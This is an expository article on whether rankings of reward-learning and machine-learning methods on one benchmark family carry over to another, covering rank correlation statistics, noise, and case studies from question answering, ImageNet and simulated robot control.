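# Do method rankings on one benchmark family predict rankings on another?

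## What is being ranked, and how agreement between two rankings is measured

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers a goal from human judgments and an agent then learns to pursue it. The field exists because people can recognise many good outcomes that they cannot express as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A simple hand-written score, computed from the robot's sensors, captures the intention only roughly, and the robot will often maximise the score without doing what its owner wanted.

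Researchers have proposed many ways to learn rewards, and they compare them on benchmarks, which are standard tasks with standard scores. Each comparison ranks the methods from best to worst, and someone with a new task, often one that has no score, will be tempted to use the top-ranked method. How sensible that is depends on whether the ranking on one benchmark family (a group of tasks of one kind, such as simulated robot locomotion, Atari games or questions in English) holds on another. The same problem affects oversight techniques, the procedures by which people or weaker models supervise or judge a stronger model, because people will have to choose them for settings where nobody has tested them.

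### From comparisons to behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward from its environment, and adjusts its policy (the rule for choosing actions based on what it observes) to collect more reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues scaled this up to neural networks with a procedure that runs in a loop.

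The agent acts for a while with its current policy. The software cuts two clips of one to two seconds from recordings of its behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equal or says they can't be compared. The software then trains a reward model, here a neural network that assigns a number to every step of behaviour, to fit all the judgments so far. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the backbone, improves the policy using those numbers as the reward, and the improved policy generates the next clips. Contractors judged each pair in three to five seconds. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the robot and Atari tasks that Christiano and colleagues tried, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a written reward.

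The step from choices to numbers rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let R(A) be the sum of the reward model's numbers over clip A, and R(B) the sum over clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If two clips have equal totals, the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being picked. A clip that leads by 1 has a probability of 0.73, and one that leads by 2 has 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards the recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the clip the person picked, so it is 0.31 if that probability was 0.73 and 1.31 if it was 0.27.

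Only the difference R(A) − R(B) affects the prediction, so adding 10 to every clip's total changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore determine only differences in reward, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. The absolute level of a learned reward has no meaning, which is one reason researchers judge a method by the behaviour it finally produces.

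The same method trains chatbots, with two answers to one prompt in place of the two clips. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls these answers "chosen" and "rejected". The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Robotics still uses the method too. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that handles both images and text replaces the person and compares scenes of a simulated robot arm. The Bradley-Terry formula, or an extension of it to longer lists, is used to fit the reward, and the Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) algorithm trains the arm.

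### Methods are bundles, and so are benchmarks

In a ranking, a method is a training procedure that anyone can run afresh on each benchmark. Each method combines many choices. For example, Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models, assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, and asked the judge to compare the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most. The last choice made performance worse on some of their tasks, so applying advice from one task to another was already difficult in this early work.

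*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared two such bundles on a benchmark built for preference-based reinforcement learning. PrefPPO is the 2017 procedure with a newer backbone, PPO. PEBBLE uses SAC as its backbone, lets the agent explore before the first comparison, and rescores all old experience whenever the reward model changes. To make the comparison fair, both methods were given the early exploration and the same way of choosing pairs. PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO on most tasks, by the widest margins in manipulation. But the two still had different backbones, so this ranking of "preference methods" is partly a ranking of SAC against PPO.

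*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) separates the reward source from the backbone, the algorithm that learns the policy. The work is in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. About 100 crowd workers compared clips, and a reward model trained on their choices scored the dataset. One of three backbones (IQL, CQL or TD3BC) then learned a policy from the scored data. Because the reward model is finished before the backbone starts, any reward source can be paired with any backbone. Yuan and colleagues tested five sources with each of the three backbones, giving fifteen combinations to rank.

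A benchmark also combines a task, a score, and a person or program that supplies the judgments, so two studies can use the same task and still run different benchmarks. Hiring people to judge clips for every experiment is slow, so many studies use a simulated teacher, a program that computes its preferences from the task's true reward while the learner sees only the preferences. Lee and colleagues wrote six such teachers. One is always right, and each of the others has a single human flaw or habit, such as choosing wrongly 10% of the time, giving more weight to the end of the clip, or refusing to compare two clips in which nothing good happens. Both PEBBLE and PrefPPO often did badly with teachers that could give wrong labels. The choice of teacher can also change scores greatly. On the Atari game Breakout, the same backbone in Yuan and colleagues' experiments averaged 3.0 points with labels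 from a scripted teacher and 33.5 with labels from the crowd.

The families that come up most often look like this.

| Family | Example task | What the agent must do | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Walker-walk | Make a simulated two-legged body walk | Reward earned, relative to training on the true reward |
| Navigation | AntMaze | Steer a four-legged body through a maze | Scale with random play at 0 and an expert at 100 |
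| Manipulation | Button Press | Push a button with a robot arm | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Discrete control | Breakout (Atari) | Knock out bricks with a ball and paddle | Game points |
| Language | SQuAD | Find the words in a passage that answer a question | Share of answers that match exactly |

### Order, as distinct from scores and trained models

A trained model is the fixed result of running a method once on particular data, and it often doesn't work outside that data. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that a model trained only on SQuAD performs poorly on other question-answering benchmarks. These findings don't show whether the *method* is any good elsewhere. Testing that requires running the method and its competitors on the other benchmark's own training data and comparing the results.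 Liu and colleagues did this with 20 methods, and they call the degree to which two benchmarks rank the same methods alike "concurrence".

A method's score can change between benchmarks even if its rank does not. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, IQL with crowd labels and their simplest reward model averaged 73 on locomotion, 56 in the mazes and 49 with a simulated robot hand, on a scale that runs from random play to expert play. The drop may only mean that the hand is harder to control. If every rival's score drops by at least as much, IQL is still the one to pick.

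*DataDecide* (2025), in a neighbouring field, studies how to choose training data for a large language model by first trying each candidate dataset on small models. It reports prediction error, which is how far the forecast score lies from the real one, separately from "decision accuracy", which is the share of pairs of datasets for which results from the small models correctly identify the better one. If the forecasts were ten points too low for every dataset, the prediction error would be large but the decision accuracy would be perfect.

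The question is whether methods rank in the same order on both benchmarks. Order is almost all we can compare when scores are game points in one family and success rates in the other. Ranks omit the size of the gaps between methods, so a method that wins narrowly and one that wins by a wide margin both get rank 1.

Studies also differ in whether they retune each method's settings for a new benchmark. Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each environment. Liu and colleagues carried over the settings that suited SQuAD and added five randomly drawn alternatives. Retuning shows which method performs best with well-chosen settings, while carrying settings over shows which performs best on a new benchmark without retuning. The two approaches could easily rank the same methods differently.

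### Rho and tau

Two statistics do most of the work of comparing rankings, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) sets out both. For Spearman's rho, take each method's rank on one benchmark, subtract its rank on the other to get d, square the differences and add them up. With n methods and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Kendall's tau goes through the methods pair by pair. Let C be the number of pairs in the same order on both benchmarks and D the number in opposite order, which are the reversals. Then

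tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Both run from −1, for a completely reversed order, to 1, for an identical one.

In an invented example, a locomotion benchmark ranks four methods in the order W, X, Y, Z, and a manipulation benchmark ranks them W, Y, X, Z. The methods' ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Of the six pairs of methods, five keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

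Tau can be converted into the share of pairs that keep their order, which is easier to picture. Since C and D together make up all the pairs, that share is (1 + tau)/2. In the example, it is (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83, or five pairs in six. A tau of 0 means that half the pairs kept their order, which is what shuffling would give on average. A tau of 0.5 means that three pairs in four kept their order.

The two statistics diverge when one method moves a long way, because rho squares the distance. Suppose W drops from first to last and the other three each move up one place. Three of the six pairs reverse, tau is 0, and rho is −0.2. If instead W stays first and the other three reverse their order, three pairs again reverse and tau is still 0, but rho is +0.2. These two cases are very different for someone who just wants a good method, because the benchmark's winner is the worst choice available in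 the first case and the best in the second.

Neither Kendall's tau nor Spearman's rho measures selection loss, the amount by which the method picked from a benchmark falls short of the best available one. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) gives an example with 25 training datasets, and hence 300 pairs. If a ranking puts the worst dataset first but keeps the others in the correct order, only 24 pairs are wrong, so 92% are still correct. Those counts give a tau of (276 − 24)/300 = 0.84. Rho is 0.77, because one dataset moves 24 places and the other 24 move one place each, so the squared differences in rank sum to 600.

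Rho and tau also depend heavily on which methods are included. For example, if four strong methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one benchmark and 2, 4, 1, 3 on another, rho and tau are both 0. Adding two weak methods that come fifth and sixth on both benchmarks raises rho to 0.71 and tau to 0.6, although the order of the top four is as unpredictable as before. A high correlation over a list that includes weak baselines may therefore show only that those baselines do poorly on both benchmarks.

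Published tables also contain ties. In Yuan and colleagues' results, several combinations score exactly 0.00 on the largest AntMaze layouts. Tied methods each receive the average of the ranks they cover. The short formula for rho doesn't apply when there are ties, so one computes rho as the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. If every method scores zero, there is no ranking to compare and both statistics are undefined.

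### How little a few methods can prove

Studies of reward learning seldom compare more than a handful of methods, and short rankings agree by chance surprisingly often. Lane's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* works through an example with five items. If one ranking is held fixed, the other can be shuffled into 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. One of these matches perfectly, and four more, each with one pair of neighbours swapped, give a rho of 0.9. The probability of getting 0.9 or higher by chance is 5 in 120, or about 4%. A two-sided test, which also counts strong negative correlations, doubles this to about 8%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

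The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* lists how large rho must be to be statistically significant for other numbers of methods. A two-sided test at 5% uses the one-sided 2.5% column.

| Methods compared | Smallest rho that is significant (two-sided, 5%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | None: even perfect agreement falls short |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
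| 12 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.45 |

With six methods, a rho of 0.89 means that the two rankings differ by two separate swaps of adjacent methods. With four methods, there are only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.083, so even perfect agreement is not significant at the 0.05 level.

A result that misses the threshold doesn't show that rankings fail to transfer, and people get this wrong at least as often as they over-read a high number. The remedy is to ask which true values the data leave open. Suppose someone compares twelve methods on two families and finds a rho of 0.31. Bonett and Wright (2000, online 2025), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed an improved standard error for rho, and *An introduction to new robust linear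 and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives an interval based on their work:

tanh( arctanh(rho) ± 1.96 × √( (1 + rho²/2) / (n − 3) ) )

The function arctanh stretches the scale so that the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical, and tanh converts the result back into a correlation. With rho at 0.31 and n at 12, the interval on the stretched scale is 0.32 ± 0.67, which converts back to a range from about −0.33 to 0.76. Twelve methods are therefore too few to distinguish a true correlation of −0.3, which would make the benchmark mildly misleading, from one near 0.8, which would make it a very useful guide. By the York table, an observed rho of 0.31 first becomes significant with 41 methods.

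Even this is probably optimistic, because the test and the interval both treat methods as independent draws. The fifteen combinations that Yuan and colleagues ranked are three backbones crossed with five reward sources, so five of them share IQL and their scores will tend to rise and fall together. If the backbone mostly determines the score, the fifteen entries carry little more information than three.

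### Noise that looks like disagreement

Two benchmarks can also disagree because neither ranking was measured precisely. Reinforcement learning results vary from run to run with the seed, the number that sets the program's random choices. For Breakout, Yuan and colleagues report an average over three seeds of 79.9 points with the game's true reward and 33.5 with crowd labels, with standard deviations of 42.0 and 10.8. These figures imply a standard error of about 25 points for the difference, so the gap of 46 is less than two standard errors. On another Atari game, Q*bert, crowd labels scored 11,302 points and the true reward 11,013. That difference of 289 points has a standard error of about 970, so a rerun could easily reverse the order.

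Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between methods. Suppose the methods' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and repeated runs of any one method have a standard deviation of 8.7. Averaging three seeds divides the noise variance by three, from about 75 to 25. The variance of the true scores is also 5² = 25, so the reliability is 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5.

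Low reliability drags correlations towards zero by a predictable amount. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the attenuation formula, which goes back to Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability on benchmark 1 × reliability on benchmark 2)

If the true correlation between two families is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the expected observed value is 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4. Even if the true orders were identical, one would expect to see only about 0.5. (Spearman derived the formula for scores. With ranks it is an approximation.)

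Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated psychological tests with realistic amounts of noise, and the noise reduced a true correlation of 0.78 between two tasks to 0.33. Psychologists had debated for years whether such low correlations meant that the tasks measured different abilities. The same question arises when the correlation between locomotion and manipulation benchmarks is low.

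Running the formula backwards, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root, works only if the reliabilities are high and well known. When Rouder and colleagues tried it in simulations with a true value of 0.80, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and a tenth of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The reliabilities are themselves estimates, and very imprecise ones when there are only three seeds per method. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) shows that the standard interval for a corrected correlation ignores this uncertainty and can be much too narrow.

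More seeds are the better cure. Ellis gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the effect of multiplying the number of measurements by k:

new reliability = k × old / (1 + (k − 1) × old)

Going from three seeds to nine raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.75. If reliability rises this much on both benchmarks, the observed correlation for a true correlation of 0.8 rises from 0.4 to 0.6. However, adding seeds averages out only the noise that differs between runs. If all nine runs reuse one batch of human labels, any oddity in that batch affects all nine, and the computed reliability will be too high.

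Repeated runs also provide a baseline for judging a correlation between families. Correlating two rankings of the same methods on the *same* benchmark, each from a different set of seeds, estimates the benchmark's reliability. That correlation is roughly the highest to expect with a different benchmark that is equally reliable. If two locomotion rankings correlate at 0.5, a correlation of 0.4 between locomotion and manipulation is close to the maximum. If they correlate at 0.95, the same 0.4 means that the order of the methods really does differ between the two families.

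## The view that rankings carry over

The optimistic view is that a ranking made on one benchmark mostly holds on others. Moritz Hardt makes the general case in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that accuracy changes from one dataset to the next, even when the datasets are similar, but that the order of the models stays much the same. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

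His main example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports how existing classifiers did on newly collected test photographs. On one version of the new test set, the top thirteen models all lost some accuracy, but none moved more than one place in the ranking.

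Why expect this to hold for datasets that differ more? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point out that a benchmark score on its own supports only claims about new data of the same kind, and that anyone who wants to go further should state the extra assumption they need. In this case the assumption has two parts. Methods differ in general quality, so a network that trains stably or copes well with noisy labels should help on almost any task. And benchmarks that look different on the surface make many of the same demands. The simplest way to write this down is

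score = ease of the benchmark + general quality of the method + fit between the two

The first term is the same for every method, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Let Q be the standard deviation of general quality among the methods, and F the standard deviation of fit. If a method's fit to one benchmark is unrelated to its fit to another, the correlation between two benchmarks is Q²/(Q² + F²). With Q at 10 points and F at 5, the correlation is 100/125 = 0.8. People who expect rankings to carry over believe that Q is large compared with F. But Q depends on which methods are compared. For a set of methods with Q at only 3 points on the same benchmarks, and F still at 5, the correlation drops to 9/34, or about 0.26.

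### Twenty methods on 32 question-answering benchmarks

Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough test on methods, retraining every method on each benchmark. They measured concurrence using both the ordinary correlation between scores on the two benchmarks and Kendall's tau, and treated a tau above 0.8 as high.

The 20 methods date from 2016 to 2020. Ten are older designs that learn the task without a pretrained language model. The other ten fine-tune pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, meaning that they continue the models' training on the benchmark's data. Training every method on 32 benchmarks, with six settings per method, took 3,840 runs.

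Six of the benchmarks use questions that people wrote, but the questions differ a good deal. SQuAD's crowd workers wrote theirs while looking at a Wikipedia passage, NaturalQuestions uses queries that people typed into a search engine, and DROP requires arithmetic on numbers in the text. Tau for any two of these benchmarks ranged from 0.69 (NaturalQuestions and DROP) to 0.94 (SQuAD and QAMR), which means that 85% to 97% of method pairs kept their order.

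That is impressive, but the ten pretrained methods are much better than the ten older ones. Almost every pretrained method beats almost every older one on all six benchmarks, and these easy comparisons make up 100 of the 190 pairs. The published scores can be used to repeat the calculation within each group.

| Benchmarks | Tau, all 20 methods | Tau, 10 older methods | Tau, 10 pretrained methods |
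|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD and QAMR | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| SQuAD and NewsQA | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD and NaturalQuestions | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| SQuAD and DROP | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| NaturalQuestions and DROP | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

The last two columns are calculated from Liu and colleagues' score tables. Between NaturalQuestions and DROP, 19 of the 45 pairs of older methods reverse order, which gives a tau of (26 − 19)/45 = 0.16. Only 2 of the 45 pairs of pretrained methods reverse. Another 8 reversals are in pairs of one older and one pretrained method, all because the smaller BERT model did badly on DROP. In total, 29 of the 190 pairs reverse, which gives the published tau of 0.69.

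The order of the pretrained methods carries over very well, and the order of the older ones much less reliably. Part of the difference may be noise. The older methods all score within 3.4 points of each other on NaturalQuestions, and three of the designs appear twice, with and without some extra linguistic inputs. Ten methods is also a small sample. Taus between unrelated rankings of ten items scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a tau of 0.16 is no evidence of agreement and 0.42 is weak evidence.

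The ranking of methods also changed little when Liu and colleagues cut SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 examples to 20,000. Every method's score fell. RaSoR, the oldest design, dropped from 65% to 55%, and the smaller BERT from 81% to 75%. But the ranking on the reduced benchmark had a tau of 0.94 with the ranking on the full one, and it predicted the order on NewsQA slightly better than full SQuAD did (0.89 against 0.87). The tau with full SQuAD was still 0.87 with 10,000 examples, and fell to 0.77 with 1,000.

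### Where the agreement broke down

Liu and colleagues looked for benchmarks that didn't fit the pattern and found one in bAbI, a set of small puzzles that a program generates from a toy world. In a typical puzzle, Mary goes to the bathroom and then to the office, and the question is where she is now. They used the 11 bAbI tasks that they could convert to the right format, with 900 training examples each. The ranking of methods on these tasks was largely unrelated to their ranking on questions written by people.

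They attribute this to methods tending to score either near 100% or near chance. On the first task, 18 of the 20 methods got everything right, and a benchmark on which nearly all methods tie can't reproduce another benchmark's ranking. Giving the methods 9,000 examples made ties more common, because almost all methods were then perfect on almost all tasks.

Ties don't explain all the differences between rankings, though, because some rankings reverse. The two methods that failed the first task were versions of SpanBERT, and the larger one ranked second of all 20 on SQuAD. It scored 61% on a puzzle that every older design solved perfectly, and ten times as much data didn't help. On a task that requires combining three facts, it scored 9%, while BiDAF++, a design nearly 20 points behind it on SQuAD, scored 100%.

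Two more artificial benchmarks help to separate surface similarity from shared demands. For the first, Liu and colleagues filled passages with random words and made each question a garbled copy of the words around the answer, so a method only had to match similar words. The older methods ranked much as they do on SQuAD, but pretraining didn't help, and the larger RoBERTa scored 0.5% while the older FusionNet scored 65%. Using real Wikipedia passages instead of random words didn't bring the rankings into line with SQuAD's either, with a tau of −0.19 over all 20 methods.

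The second benchmark contains no normal sentences either. Its passages are strings of facts from the database Wikidata, such as an astronaut's name followed by "birthplace" and a city. But its questions refer to things in different terms, so a method may have to recognise that NASA is a space agency. Its ranking of methods agreed well with SQuAD's, with a tau of 0.86 calculated from the published scores. Two benchmarks can thus rank methods similarly despite looking nothing alike, if the same abilities help on both. This supports the general-quality argument, but someone with an untested task still has to know which abilities it requires, and they can't work that out from how the task looks or how realistic it is.

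### Giving every model the same preparation

Hardt concedes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years do not extend to today's multi-task language benchmarks. One reason is that developers train language models on different and often secret collections of text, some of which may resemble the test. He compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed harder, where finding the better student requires correcting for preparation.

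In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same preparation for each benchmark. They used 61 open models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and 24 benchmarks covering areas such as grammar, common sense, mathematics and medicine. They first tested each model as it was. Then they fine-tuned it separately on each benchmark's training data, for five passes at each of three learning rates, kept the version that did best on held-out validation data, and tested again.

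Before fine-tuning, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, so about a quarter of all pairs of models changed order from one benchmark to the other. After fine-tuning, the average rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of only 0.55 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.84 after. NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without supplying a passage, had been the biggest outlier, and its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Showing the model five solved examples just before each question, a weaker form of preparation, gave an average tau of 0.61.

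Equal preparation thus removed about half of the disagreement, cutting the share of pairs that changed order from 24% to 12%. The scores after fine-tuning also looked much more like a single scale of quality. In a principal component analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the one combination of scores that captured the most variation accounted for 70% of it before fine-tuning and 86% after. Among base models (those that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions), rankings by skill at predicting ordinary text before any fine-tuning correlated with later benchmark rankings at an average tau of 0.78.

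The choice of benchmarks inflates these numbers somewhat. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. They dropped a sixth because its initial ranking ran opposite to nearly all the others, which they attributed to an odd prompt. They may well be right about the prompt, but someone with a new task can't exclude that task for being an outlier.

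The research organisation Epoch AI examined the same question without any fine-tuning, for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). It computed Spearman's rho for each pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's write-up swaps the two figures, but its summary states that agreement is higher within categories.) The fairly small drop suggests that rankings carry over between categories only somewhat less well than within them.

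### How much of this is just size?

One obvious objection to using these results to choose a method is that Epoch AI and, for the most part, Zhang and colleagues ranked trained models rather than methods. A model trained with a hundred times more computation will do better on nearly everything, and that alone can make a ranking very stable. Someone choosing between two ways of learning a reward needs to know which works better at the model size they can train.

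Zhang and colleagues' own breakdown strongly supports this objection. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average tau after fine-tuning was 0.28, so 36% of pairs reversed from one benchmark to another. It was 0.42 for models with 6 to 7 billion parameters and 0.43 for those with 9 to 10 billion. The model families show the same pattern. Tau was 0.88 for the Pythia models, which all learned from the same quantity of text but range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It was 0.30 for the Yi models, which differ in training computation by less than a factor of two. As Zhang and colleagues note, comparing models of similar size removes the main difference between them. It also makes chance errors in the scores matter more, so the true agreement among similar models is probably somewhat higher than 0.28, but it should not be expected to reach 0.76.

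Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks includes models ranging from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

Liu and colleagues' study partly avoids the objection. They trained every method afresh on every benchmark, and size can be held roughly constant by comparing only the five pretrained methods labelled "base", the smaller versions. Calculated from the published scores, the tau between these methods' order on SQuAD and their order on another benchmark is 1.0 for QAMR, 0.8 for HotpotQA and NaturalQuestions, and 0.6 for NewsQA and DROP. Five methods can't prove much, but that is decent agreement. However, the study covers only question answering, and each pretrained method starts from the same weights on every benchmark, so only the fine-tuning is new. The ten older methods had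 no such common starting point, and their order transferred poorly.

Evidence from outside language has to come mostly from images. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could at the same scale. It has 1,000 different categories, and software chose the images from the web by their captions, with no human checking the labels. They trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch, with an equal tuning budget for each. The best design reached about 60% accuracy, against 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets. Two unrelated rankings of nine items have a 1 in 362,880 chance of matching.

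This is the clearest result in favour of rankings carrying over, because it concerns methods and their scores collapsed. However, the nine designs are landmarks from a decade of progress, starting with AlexNet in 2012 and continuing to much stronger successors. Their ImageNet scores range from 57% to 85%, so Q in the formula above is about as large as it could be.

In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) drew 500 network designs at random from one broad template, kept only those that need about the same amount of computation, and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other image datasets. The rank correlation with ImageNet was strong for a dataset of insect photographs and moderate for three others, including one of skin lesions. It was strongly negative for a dataset of power line photographs and one of natural scenes,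 so designs that did well on ImageNet tended to do badly there. One cause was the number of categories. When the researchers cut ImageNet down to two categories, the designs' ranking became practically unrelated to their ranking on the full version.

The two studies disagree about the same pair of datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt found that their nine designs rank in the same order on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, to within the error bars. Tuggener and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between the two. The comparison is imperfect because the training also differed (Tuggener and colleagues made only ten passes through ImageNet). But one would expect rankings to agree less when the designs are closer in quality, and Tuggener and colleagues' random designs, which all use the same amount of compute, vary much less in quality than Salaudeen and Hardt's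 milestones from ten years of research.

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) shows how much of the agreement comes from pretrained weights by comparing 16 networks on 12 image datasets. When the networks were fine-tuned from weights learned on ImageNet, their ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.96 with their average accuracy on the new datasets. When the same designs were trained from random weights, the correlation was 0.55 overall, 0.86 on the larger datasets, and 0.29 (not statistically significant) on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples.

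Pretraining does not guarantee that rankings carry over either. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested pretrained models on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as sorting wildlife camera pictures. On several of them, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better.

In reward learning, the view is therefore more plausible for language models than for robots. Reward models for chatbots usually start from a pretrained language model, as did the methods whose rankings were most stable. Methods for simulated robots typically train small networks from random weights. A fair comparison gives each of these methods the same network and the same amount of training, which removes the differences that carry over best between benchmarks.

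## The view that rankings hold only where they were measured

The opposite view is that a benchmark ranking is evidence about that benchmark and little else. In the score formula given earlier, this would mean that fit varies much more than general quality. Every method depends on assumptions, such as how large rewards are, when an episode ends or where the data comes from. The top method may rank first simply because its assumptions suit the test. If so, a small change to the test that few people would think to report could move it out of first place.

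Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue for this view in machine learning generally. They averaged the scores of 55 language models over each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from the eight in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Six models came first on at least one set, and there were almost 60 different top threes. This is fairly weak evidence, because many of the models were variants of one design and probably close in quality. Two rankings of 55 models can also agree closely overall while the top few swap places. Stronger evidence would be cases where a small change to a benchmark produces a large change in the order.

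### One robot, two benchmarks

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, found such a case in the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. Researchers use two versions of it, one from OpenAI Gym and one from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC). Both run on the same physics simulator, but they differ in three ways:

- The DMC robot has an extra joint in its torso.
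- The DMC reward for each step always lies between 0 and 1. The Gym reward is a bonus for staying upright plus a bonus for speed, minus a small charge for effort.
- Gym ends the episode when the robot topples. DMC leaves it on the ground, earning nothing, until 1,000 steps have passed.

Voelcker and colleagues ran four algorithms, SAC, MBPO, ALM and DIAYN, on both versions, with the same settings and 30 seeds. SAC learns only from real experience. MBPO and ALM are model-based, so they also learn to predict how the environment will respond to an action. MBPO starts from states the robot has visited, uses its model to predict what would happen next, and trains SAC on a mixture of real and predicted steps. DIAYN receives no reward and is trained to produce a set of behaviours that a classifier can tell apart.

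MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC on the Gym Hopper, but they earned no reward on the DMC Hopper, where SAC struggled yet still learned something. DIAYN learned a variety of moving skills in its original Gym experiments, but on DMC the robot went straight into one of several fixed poses and stayed there. Fixed poses are easy to tell apart, and on DMC a fallen robot can hold one for the rest of the episode.

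To test whether early termination explains the difference between the Gym and DMC results, Voelcker and colleagues also ran the Gym Hopper without it. MBPO struggled, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. The termination rule may therefore explain part of MBPO's collapse on DMC, but it can't explain ALM's. Moderate retuning on DMC didn't restore either method's performance.

Being model-based does not by itself explain the failures, because TD-MPC2, another model-based method, does well on the DMC Hopper. Before each action, TD-MPC2 tries out many short action sequences in its model, adds up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the state where each sequence ends, and favours the best. Voelcker and colleagues did not run TD-MPC2 on the Gym version, which might have required large changes to its code, so we don't know whether it would keep its rank there.

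### Why the order changed

With thirty seeds, the result is very secure for these two Hopper tasks, but they are only one pair of benchmarks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and fifteen DMC tasks. MBPO did better than SAC across the Gym tasks. On DMC it at best matched SAC, and on six tasks it never improved on a random policy (their next paper counts seven). ALM failed in the same way, but learned well once they stopped training it on model-generated data.

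They tried many remedies, including replacing MBPO's learned model with the simulator itself, so that every generated step was correct. Even then, MBPO did not reliably outperform SAC on DMC, and they concluded that the gap was fundamental.

A year later, in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) found two rather mundane causes of MBPO's failures on DMC tasks. First, MBPO trains one network to predict both the next state and the reward. On the tasks where it fails, the two targets have very different scales, so errors in the reward barely affect training and the network predicts rewards near zero. Steps generated by this network make up 95% of MBPO's training data, so the agent learns that no action brings a reward. Second, MBPO predicts the change in state rather than the new state, which made its predictions much less certain on the DMC task they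 studied most closely.

Rescaling the targets and having the network predict the new state directly let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed, and it did as well on Gym as before. The two remaining failures are both Hopper tasks. On one, removing a contact sensor from the robot's observations brought MBPO level with SAC.

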